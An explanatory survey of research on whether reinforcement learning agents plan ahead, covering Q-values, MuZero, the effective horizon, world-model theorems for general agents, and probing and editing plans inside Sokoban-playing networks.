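# Do reinforcement learning agents plan ahead, and do they keep simple safety properties?

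## What do planning, lookahead and a shallow safety property mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a board game, a video game or a simulated road. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward, without ever telling it which action was right. This method has produced programs that play Go better than any human, and engineers also apply it to autonomous driving, where mistakes are more serious than in a game.

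A trained agent may choose its actions by predicting their consequences, as a chess player does when working out an exchange of pieces, or it may react to its current situation using rules that have worked before. The two methods can produce similar behavior. Agents with excellent scores sometimes get into danger that they could have avoided by looking a few steps ahead. Researchers use "planning", "lookahead" and "search" in overlapping senses, and much of the disagreement about what agents do arises because researchers mean different things by these words.

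### States, rewards and Q-values on a five-square grid

In a simple example game, five squares labelled A to E form a row. The agent starts on B and can move left or right. A coin worth 1 lies on A and a coin worth 10 lies on E. Picking up either coin ends the game, and every other move earns nothing.

The square the agent stands on is the state, and "left" and "right" are the actions. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, such as "always go right". In a game with millions of possible screens, the policy is usually a neural network. In the textbook-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

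Most agents also discount, which means they count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the next move and r₁ the reward for the one after. Going left from B brings 1 at once, while going right brings 0, then 0, then 10. With γ = 0.9, the 10 is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 at the start, so going right is much better. With γ = 0.3, it is worth only 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, so going left is better. The discount factor alone can therefore make the best policy short-sighted.

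The numbers 1 and 8.1 are action values, or Q-values. A Q-value is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. For γ = 0.9 they are:

| Square | Q-value of left | Q-value of right |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 8.1 |
| C | 7.29 | 9 |
| D | 8.1 | 10 |

An agent can learn this table without anyone explaining the game to it. In the classic method, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the pair it just used towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate at the new state. The first time the agent steps from D to E, its estimate for "right" on D moves towards 10. On some later visit, a step from C to D moves the estimate for "right" on C towards 0.9 × 10 = 9. The big coin's effect on the estimates spreads backwards in this way, one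 square at a time, until it reaches B.

After that, the agent on B compares two stored numbers and goes right. The far coin has affected this choice, but the agent does not predict anything about C, D or E when it chooses.

### Agents that search with a model

An agent that learns like this is model-free, meaning that nobody gives it a world model or explicitly teaches it one. A world model is a representation that can be used to predict the next state from the current state and an action. On the grid, it would contain facts such as "right from C leads to D". According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), model-free agents need little computation when they decide, because they rely on cached values, but they need a lot of experience beforehand and adapt poorly to change. If a wall appears between C and D, the agent with the table will keep bumping into it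 until new experience lowers the old values. An agent that knows about the wall and simulates its moves would turn left immediately.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, the best-known agent that plans by simulating. MuZero starts without the rules of the game and learns a model with three parts. The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers inside the network. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates which moves look promising and how much reward lies ahead. The hidden states need not resemble the real board, because MuZero is trained only to make these estimates and the predicted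 rewards accurate.

MuZero can apply the dynamics function repeatedly to follow a line of play that has not happened. It does this inside Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined lines and concentrates on the branches that look best. Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. The probability that MuZero then picks a move depends on how often the search visited it.

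On the five-square grid MuZero would go right, as the table does. The score cannot tell the two apart.

Some agents that can search don't depend on it. When Schrittwieser and colleagues limited MuZero to a single simulation, so that it chose moves from its policy network alone, it still played Atari well. More search improved its Atari scores slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, whereas MuZero gained much more from search in Go. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. Asking whether a trained agent plans ahead means asking about decision-time planning, in which the agent works out consequences before it acts. Researchers distinguish this from background planning, in which a model helps improve the policy during training, partly because of results like these.

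"Model-free" describes only how an agent was trained. A network trained without a model might still learn something like one.

### Two definitions of planning

Reinforcement learning researchers have usually said that an agent plans if it consults an explicit world model to find the actions with the best long-term consequences. On that definition a model-free agent cannot plan, and vocabulary settles the matter before anyone looks inside a network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore loosened it. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions and require that an agent

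1. forms plans,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. is influenced by them when it acts.

This definition of planning does not depend on how the agent makes its predictions. Bush and colleagues point out that it is close to older usage. Classical AI treated planning as finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and neuroscientists define it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

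Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan differently, as just a sequence of future actions. (Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them back.) They use two tests to determine whether a network causally represents a plan. The first uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from the network's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. The probe must predict the agent's future actions accurately enough. In the second test, the researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different plan, and the agent's behaviour must change to match. A successful probe is weak evidence without this intervention, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

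Search is a separate and more demanding idea. Taufeeque and colleagues use the word only for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

The two definitions classify some real cases differently. A network might draft one route, detect a wall across it and bend the route around the wall. Bush and colleagues would count this as planning, because the network formed a plan, judged it by its consequences and acted on the result. Under the stricter definition it has not clearly searched, because it never compared two complete routes and chose the better one. Neither usage is wrong, but a headline such as "agent learns to plan" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

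Lookahead is weaker than either. An agent looks ahead if it uses information about future moves or states to choose its present action, whether or not it compares alternatives. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) contrast lookahead with heuristics that depend only on the current position, such as playing a knight fork because the arrangement of the pieces allows one. They tested for lookahead along a single line of play and acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

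### Why a readable plan can exist without search

Suppose a neural network plays the five-square game perfectly. For each square, a researcher's probe finds an activation that matches the direction in which the agent will leave that square. When the agent starts from B, the probe reads right, right, right, so the researcher can see the plan three moves in advance. The researcher then changes the activation for C to "left", and the agent turns back when it reaches C, so the plan is also causally represented.

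Still, the network may have learned those three arrows the way the Q-learner learned its table, through many games of trial and error, without ever comparing the coin on A with the coin on E during play. The perfect score shows that the arrows are good ones and the intervention shows that the agent follows them, but neither shows how the network arrived at them.

A Sokoban agent faces levels it has never seen, so it cannot have memorised an arrow for each square and has to compute its plan on the spot. It might do this through a chain of good heuristics or by comparing candidate plans, and the finished plan would look the same either way. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in their Sokoban network and, with low confidence, no search. But when Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they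 found a mechanism by which competing paths suppress one another.

### Safety properties, shallow and minimal

Most of the safety terms used here come from *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021). A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run of an agent in its environment. On the grid, "B, right, C, right, D, right, E" is a trace. A safety property labels every state safe or unsafe, and it holds if the agent never reaches an unsafe state. Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 such properties for Atari games, with labels based on the number of lives left, the score or the pixels on the screen. They concede that the choice was highly subjective.

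An agent can have a high expected reward and still violate a safety property. Expected reward is an average, so one disaster in a thousand games may hardly change it, but that one disaster is enough to violate the property.

Some violations are much easier to avoid than others. Giacobbe and Kroening call a property shallow if every unsafe state in a trace comes at most 10 frames (about a sixth of a second of play) after a state from which a safe strategy still existed. Their example is the shooting game *Assault*, where firing too often in a short time overheats the gun and the player loses a life. A bar on the screen shows the heat. The agent can prevent overheating by not firing, even on the frame just before it would happen.

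A minimal property is one that an agent must satisfy to reach even 10% of the human reference score. In *Bowling*, Giacobbe and Kroening label a state unsafe if the ball has missed all the pins. Avoiding these states is a minimal property because an agent that keeps missing every pin scores almost nothing. But it isn't a shallow property, because by the time the ball passes the pins, the throw happened hundreds of frames earlier and the agent can no longer change the result.

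"Shallow" measures how late an escape remains possible, and "minimal" measures how much of the score depends on escaping. Every agent Giacobbe and Kroening tested violated the overheating property in *Assault*, so none satisfied every shallow property, although they had expected most agents to do so.

### Three questions to keep apart

How far ahead a task requires an agent to look is a fact about the environment, and one can often work it out without examining any agent. A player on square B who simulates only two moves and has no other information will see the small coin but miss the large one on E, which takes three moves to find. In *Assault*, one frame of warning is enough.

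*How far ahead does the agent look?* The Q-learner on B looks no moves ahead and still collects the large coin, because the values it learned in training already include future rewards. An agent could also keep its gun cool with the rule "stop firing when the bar is nearly full", or bowl well from a learned habit of where to stand, without predicting the path of the ball. Success at a task that rewards foresight is therefore weak evidence of foresight. Failure can also mislead, because an agent that overheats its gun may be unable to look even one frame ahead, or it may foresee the overheating but have learned that firing earns more reward anyway.

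*Does the agent act on what it computes?* Its network might correctly represent the route to the large coin in a form a probe can read, but the agent could still turn left because another part of the network has more influence on its choice. Ruling this out requires intervening on the network or closely examining how it turns its internal results into an action.

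## Does success at a task show that an agent looks ahead?

Researchers at Berkeley recently found that a crude procedure built on random play solves many standard benchmark tasks, which suggests that success often takes very little lookahead. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, anyone who can query it can reconstruct a world model from its choices. These theoretical results are compatible because they concern different kinds of success, and neither describes what happens inside a network when it picks a move.

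### Solving a game with random play

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) set out to explain why reinforcement learning with neural networks masters some environments and fails completely in others. They analysed a deliberately simple algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. It has two settings, k and m. To choose its first action, GORP

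1. lists every possible sequence of k actions,
2. tries each sequence m times in the real environment, finishing each game with random moves,
3. averages the total reward for each sequence, and
4. keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average.

It then fixes that action and repeats the procedure for the second action, the third and so on to the end of the game.

On the five-square grid, with no discounting and no time limit, GORP finds the best route with k = 1. From B, going left earns 1. Going right leads to C, halfway between the coins, where random play reaches each coin first half the time and so earns 5.5 on average. GORP therefore goes right. From C, it compares 3.25 for going back to B with 7.75 for going on to D, and from D it compares 5.5 for going back to C with 10 for taking the large coin. Although the large coin is three moves from B and GORP tries only one move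 systematically, random play reaches that coin often enough that moves toward it have higher average returns.

This no longer holds if we change the game so that the coin on A is worth 3 and stepping left from C or D drops the agent into a pit, which ends the game with nothing. Going right three times is still best. But a random player on C now has to go right twice in a row, which happens a quarter of the time, so the estimated value of C is only 2.5. With k = 1, GORP compares 3 with 2.5 and takes the small coin. With k = 2, it also tries "right, right", which leads to D. Random play from there earns 10 half the time, an average of 5, so GORP goes right.

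In Q-learning terms, k = 1 works when acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal. These Q-values assume that the agent moves randomly after its first action instead of making the best possible moves.

The number of random games, m, also matters because a small difference between two averages takes many games to detect. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combine k and m into one number, the effective horizon H = k + log_A(m), where A is the number of available actions. They choose k and m to make H as small as possible while giving GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon corresponds only roughly to a number of moves. With three actions, k = 1 and m = 81, it is 1 + 4 = 5.

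If only one exact sequence of T actions earns any reward, random play almost never finds it, so H is about as long as the whole game. If every correct action earns a point immediately, H is short and barely grows with T. H is just as short if all those points arrive only at the end of the game, because the random games are played to the end and their scores include those points.

An older measure, the effective planning window, counts how many steps ahead an agent must consider rewards. When all the points come at the end, the window covers the whole game, but the effective horizon remains short. How far ahead an agent must look in a task therefore depends on how well it can judge the positions where its search stops. An agent with perfect judgement does not need to search at all, as the Q-learner's table showed.

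### The evidence from 155 benchmark tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset called BRIDGE to find out whether real benchmarks resemble the easy grid or the one with the pit. It contains 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from the video game suite Procgen and 33 small grid puzzles from MiniGrid. For each task, a program enumerated every reachable state, sometimes tens of millions of them, so the researchers could calculate Q-values exactly.

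They then trained agents on each task for five million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm that adjusts a policy network directly. PPO found an optimal policy for 95 of the 155 tasks.

| Is it optimal to act greedily on the random policy's Q-values? | Tasks | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 104 | 80 | 24 |
| No | 51 | 15 | 36 |

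PPO succeeded in 77% of the tasks where it was enough to choose each action as if all later actions would be random, and in 29% of the other tasks. Even in the 15 other tasks where PPO succeeded, looking ahead a few steps and then using the random policy's Q-values would have been enough.

The effective horizon also predicted how long training would take. The number of time steps it implied had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed. For DQN (deep Q-network), which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, the correlation was 0.74. PPO's and DQN's training times had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's training time about as well as the other algorithm's training time did. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, for example, H is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved that task in under 1.5 million time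 steps, whereas the worst-case formula for a game of that length gives about 10²⁵.

All these tasks are deterministic, and GORP relies on that because it has to return repeatedly to exactly the same state to compare actions there. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces GORP with SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), which also works when outcomes are random. SQIRL trains a neural network to predict how much reward random play will collect after a given action in a given state. If k is greater than 1, it then revises the predictions k − 1 times, each time assuming that the agent will take the action with the highest predicted reward at the next step instead of a random one.

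In the randomized version of the BRIDGE tasks, the environment has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action. In more than half of these tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that neither solved. SQIRL never used a k above 5.

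### Why a short effective horizon doesn't settle the matter

Laidlaw and colleagues limited the tasks in BRIDGE to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the number of states manageable, so the tasks are shorter than the games people usually report scores on. Nobody can enumerate the states of a full Atari game, so the evidence for full-length games is indirect. On deterministic versions of seven full-length games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two and beat one of them in three more. SQIRL, in the follow-up, beat both in three of six full-length games with random elements and lost to both in two. These results suggest that long games can also have short effective horizons, but they don't measure those horizons.

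A more basic limit is that the effective horizon measures how hard it is to find a good policy during training. GORP does all its exploration before the real game begins and outputs a fixed list of actions. In a deterministic task, a player could get a perfect score by following that list without seeing the game, so a perfect score does not show that the agent looks ahead when it acts. SQIRL's trained agent does observe the state, but it picks the action with the highest predicted value, without any explicit search.

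None of this is evidence that trained agents don't plan. PPO might train a network that plans internally even when the task doesn't require it, and the effective horizon would be the same. The measure also leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in some states to similar new ones. Generalisation matters in Sokoban, which BRIDGE doesn't include, because an agent has to solve unfamiliar levels. Random play is also probably a poor guide to how good a Sokoban position is, because a single careless push can make a level unsolvable.

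### Agents that can pursue many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues tried to settle by proof whether a sufficiently flexible agent needs such a representation in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

Each of their agents receives a goal along with its observations and has no single reward. Its policy maps the goal and the history so far to an action. A goal consists of sub-goals, such as being in a certain state or taking a certain action, that the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals it must achieve in sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report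 the fault. The longest alternative then determines the depth.

An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

Theorem 1 concerns the transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that for n greater than 1 the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

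|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event as uncertain as a coin toss (P = 0.5), the bound takes these values:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

A tenfold gain in accuracy requires about a hundredfold increase in depth. More surprisingly, the last row shows that an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one, but does so for every goal up to depth 5,001, reveals as much about the coin toss as a perfect agent at depth 51.

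The bound can exceed the probability of a rare event. For P = 0.001, the bound at depth 51 with no failures is about 0.006, or six times P. A capable agent could therefore be badly wrong about how likely a one-in-a-thousand accident is and still satisfy the theorem.

### Reading a probability from the first move

In the proof, the agent has to bet on outcomes. Suppose a robot can push a door that sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.6. A researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button, after which the door must open *at most* k times in 25 pushes, or a blue button, after which the door must open *more than* k times. The first button it presses commits it to that option.

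The researcher gives the robot this goal for increasing values of k. When k is 0, blue is the better bet, and when k is 25, red is certain to win. A perfect robot switches from blue to red as soon as "at most k" becomes the more likely outcome. The chance of at most 14 openings in 25 pushes is 41%, and the chance of at most 15 is 58%, so the robot switches at k = 15. The researcher subtracts 0.5 from 15 and divides by 25 to get 0.58, close to the true value of 0.6. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be.

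Each push involves two sub-goals, getting to the door to push it and then seeing the required result. The button adds one more, so 25 pushes give a depth of 2 × 25 + 1 = 51, as in the first row of the table. The researcher only needs to see which button the robot chooses, not watch it push the door. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state yields the full model. The theorem formally assumes that the agent is competent at every goal of depth n, but the procedure only requires competence at this small set of bets.

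Nothing similar works for myopic agents, which care only about the next step. A robot trying to open one of two doors with its next push only has to pick the one more likely to open, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. By Theorem 2, a myopic agent's policy places no limit on the value of any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for every goal that it must reach immediately after its first action.

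Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. With 500 steps and bets of up to 10 repetitions, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.171 on average. With 10,000 steps and bets of up to 200 repetitions, the average error was 0.031. Longer bets helped little when the agent had seen little of its environment. With 500 steps, the error was still 0.155 at 600 repetitions.

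Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any failure rate below 1. The procedure still worked, and its average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts for competent agents. But these model-based agents each learned an explicit model and planned with it, though the procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model by querying an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether model-free training produces agents that have a model.

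### Replies and extensions

Much of the later work concerns how demanding the theorem's assumptions are. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent cannot keep its failure rate within any fixed limit δ below 1 as goals get deeper, at least if its policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the goal. The original theorem still holds at any fixed depth. But for these agents the last row of the table is less promising than it looks, because we can't count on an imperfect agent to keep its failure rate at 0.99 as depth increases without limit.

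They propose checking one transition at a time instead. Their procedure tests an agent with bets about a transition and certifies the transition if the agent's choices fit its true probability. For certified transitions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the failure rate is small, faster than the original 1/√n. In their experiment with n = 100, the guaranteed error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem. But the tester must already know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide what to certify.

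Lu and colleagues also tried this in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, an agent planning with its own learned model fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. The same agent wandered and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. So an agent can plan well in one part of its world and badly in another, even with the same planning method.

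Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent to do well on average rather than on every goal, and allows it to choose actions at random. The average error then has one term that shrinks as 1/√n and another proportional to the average failure rate. This helps explain why the DeepMind experiment worked with agents that failed some goals completely. Nayebi also stresses that a theorem of this type can only prove that an agent must represent the distinctions its goals test.

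Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about partial knowledge in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that agents that can carry out a range of language instructions must have a predictive model of part of the world, covering the states and actions that matter for those instructions. In simulated or physical tasks of any size, this is more realistic than requiring a model of everything. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task they face. These agents have only their own experience to rely on, so their memory must contain the information about the world.

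### A recoverable model without planning

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free way to train a general agent, because the training also produces a world model inside the agent. They prove that the agent's policy encodes this model, but they leave open whether the agent uses it to plan.

An argument by Cifuentes (2026) shows that the gap is wide. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to agents that act at random and cannot see the full state of their environment, if δ is below one half. Under the best policy for the bets in the proof, the agent deliberately chooses only its first move and then moves at random. Since the goals have no deadline, a robot that wanders will eventually push the door 25 times, and each push is as likely to succeed as if the robot had walked straight there. Cifuentes notes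 that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

One can turn this into an agent that doesn't plan by storing the right button for every bet in a table and letting the agent wander after it presses the button. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and bets of 25 attempts, the table needs roughly 50,000 entries. The agent looks up one entry when it acts and predicts nothing, yet it is optimal on every bet, and a researcher who questions it will recover an accurate world model.

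A defender of the stronger reading could reply that no real agent works like this. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no table could hold an answer for all of them, and a network with limited capacity has to compress the information it stores. It could do this efficiently by storing the transition probabilities once and working out each answer when needed. This is a plausible reason to expect planning in very general agents, but it rests on what training is likely to produce and doesn't follow from the theorem.

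The agents that researchers have examined most closely do not meet the theorem's conditions. A Sokoban or chess network has a single objective and no input for other goals, so nobody can offer it a bet about whether some transition will happen more than k times. The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. Neither game allows this within a single level or match, because a Sokoban player cannot retrieve a box from a corner and a chess player cannot bring back a captured pawn.

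The extraction procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so its choices would not reliably show what it knows. Lu and colleagues point out that when an agent performs badly on a transition, its behaviour alone cannot show whether its model or its planning is at fault. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such knowledge, and that researchers may still find it by probing the network's activations.

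## Do Sokoban agents trained without a world model plan?

The best evidence about planning comes from looking inside trained networks, which researchers have done most thoroughly with model-free agents that play Sokoban. They found that the agents' networks represent routes for the boxes, and when they changed those routes, the agents usually followed the new ones. Researchers still disagree about whether the networks search.

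### A game with irreversible mistakes

A standard Sokoban level has an 8 × 8 playing area with walls around it, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it. A box in a corner can never leave, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a long wall can only slide along that wall, so if no target lies along it, the level can no longer be solved, though the player may walk around for another hundred moves before it ends.

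The order of the pushes matters too, because a box on the nearest target may block the only way to another target. In a typical set-up, the agent gets 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step. A greedy agent can therefore gain a point early but miss the 10 points for finishing the level.

Most of this research uses Boxoban, a DeepMind collection with 900,000 training levels and separate test levels. The medium levels are ones that a trained network failed to solve in ten attempts, and the hard levels are ones that a stronger network failed to solve.

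### A network that runs three times per move

Some earlier agents had networks whose structure copied a planning algorithm, such as tree search. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether an agent could learn to plan without that structure. They built a network from standard parts, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC).

A ConvLSTM is a network layer with a memory laid out like the board. In the DRC, each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. It updates a square's numbers using their current values, the numbers at the eight neighbouring squares, and information about the current board. The calculation is the same for every square, so what the layer learns about pushing boxes in one part of the board also applies to the rest.

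The most studied version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The network therefore performs nine layer updates in sequence per move. Its memory carries over from move to move, so it can continue a computation it began on the previous move.

### The behavioural evidence from 2019

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, looking for three abilities that a planner should have. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

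One sign that DRC(3,3) may plan is how well it generalised. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfamiliar levels from the easiest set. An agent called I2A, which simulates moves with a learned model, solved 84%, and two networks with built-in planning structures solved 56% and 57%. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by 3.5% on levels with seven. I2A's reported loss in the same test was 34%.

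A planner should also need relatively little data. After 20 million steps, DRC(3,3) already solved 80% of the test levels, while none of the alternatives solved more than 25%. When Guez and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 different levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had practised, and a smaller version with one layer and one tick did 33.5% worse. The larger network memorised less, although larger networks are often thought more likely to memorise their training examples.

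Finally, a planner should benefit from more time to compute before it acts. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stay still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. These extra steps raised the DRC's success rate on medium levels by about 5%. A simpler network with memory but no board-like layout did not improve.

These results are consistent with planning but don't establish it. A DRC starts each level with an empty memory, and information needs several updates to travel across the board, so extra time might help even a network that only applies good rules of thumb. Conventional search also did better when it had enough time. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hard levels in 10 hours, while a deeper DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

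### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for a plan inside it. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, because what happens to a box depends only on the squares around it. They tested for two pieces of information about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will come next time.
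- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square later and, if so, which way the next such box will go.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later in the level, so the researchers could fill them in only after the level ended. They ran the agent on 3,000 levels to collect training examples for their probes and on another 1,000 to test the probes.

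For each of the five possible values, such as "left", a probe multiplies the 32 numbers at a square by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the value with the highest score. This takes only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, so the probe has little capacity to solve Sokoban by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's memory. If these had done equally well, the probes trained on the memory could have been working out the answers themselves.

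The probes on the network's memory had far higher macro F1 scores than the baselines. A probe scores well on this measure if it finds the true arrows without adding false ones, and all five values count equally. Equal weighting matters because the correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time without finding any plan. Letting the probes also see the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores the information for each square at that square.

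When the researchers drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those ticks. This suggests that thinking steps help because the plan improves while the agent waits, a more specific explanation than the 2019 results could give.

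In some levels, the researchers could watch the agent replace a bad plan. In one, the decoded plan first sends a box down a corridor by the shortest route. This route would block the corridor, so the agent could neither get behind the box to finish pushing it nor reach another box. A few ticks later, the decoded plan shows a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the plan first sends two boxes to the same target, although only one of them can reach any other target. After three ticks, the plan sends that box to a different target.

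The network still formed plans for routes between boxes and targets when the researchers removed the agent from the board, although some of these plans later disappeared for reasons they could not explain. All these examples come from handcrafted levels that make plans easy to see, so they show that such revisions happen but not how often.

### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues edited them. The 32 weights that a probe uses to score "left" also indicate which change to the network's memory would make "left" score higher. If g is the list of 32 numbers at a square and w is the list of weights for the desired value, the edit is simply

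g′ = g + w

The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 25 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. The agent normally takes the short route. They wrote "never" onto squares along that route and an arrow onto the start of the long one, and counted the attempt as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

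Almost any disturbance might make an agent leave its usual route, so the researchers also tried random edits of about the same size for comparison. The table gives success rates averaged over five sets of trained or random probes, with standard deviations for the random ones.

| What the edit redirects | Layer | Trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) |
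| Agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) |
| Agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
| Box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| Box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| Box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely, probably because some happened to make the short route less attractive. The result for boxes in layer 1 is therefore fairly weak. In layer 3, however, the trained probe redirected the box in four levels out of five, while random edits almost never did. The decoded plan also changed after successful edits, which suggests that the agent was following a new plan and that the edits hadn't merely disrupted its behavior.

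During training, the arrows appeared at about the same time as the benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million training steps. The better the probes could read the plan in a copy, the more additional medium levels that copy solved when given thinking steps.

### Long plans on hard levels

The levels in these intervention experiments needed little long-term planning. In a 2024 study done at about the same time, Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI ran a similar test on Boxoban's hard levels, which a greedy player cannot solve. They trained their DRC(3,3) for two billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues did.

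Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, while the median solution to a level in the easy training set takes only 30 steps. The network had represented a route long enough to include a push that the agent would make 50 steps later, though this doesn't mean that it had simulated 50 boards in a row.

On these harder levels, Taufeeque and colleagues needed a more careful edit to change the agent's behaviour. If h is the list of numbers at a square and p is the probe's list of weights for a direction, the direction's score is h · p. They chose a minimum score α and changed h to

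h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The formula makes the smallest change that raises the score to α, and no change if the score is already high enough. They also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. If α was too low, the edit had no effect, and if it was too high, the agent began to act randomly.

Editing a box's direction changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were in cases where the new direction would obviously ruin the level, for example by pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to leave, and edits of this kind tended not to work. So the researchers also tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if any of them worked without creating such a dead end. This best-case rate was 82.5%. It is generous because it allows three attempts, but the 49.3%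 average is lower partly because the network tends not to make moves that ruin the level.

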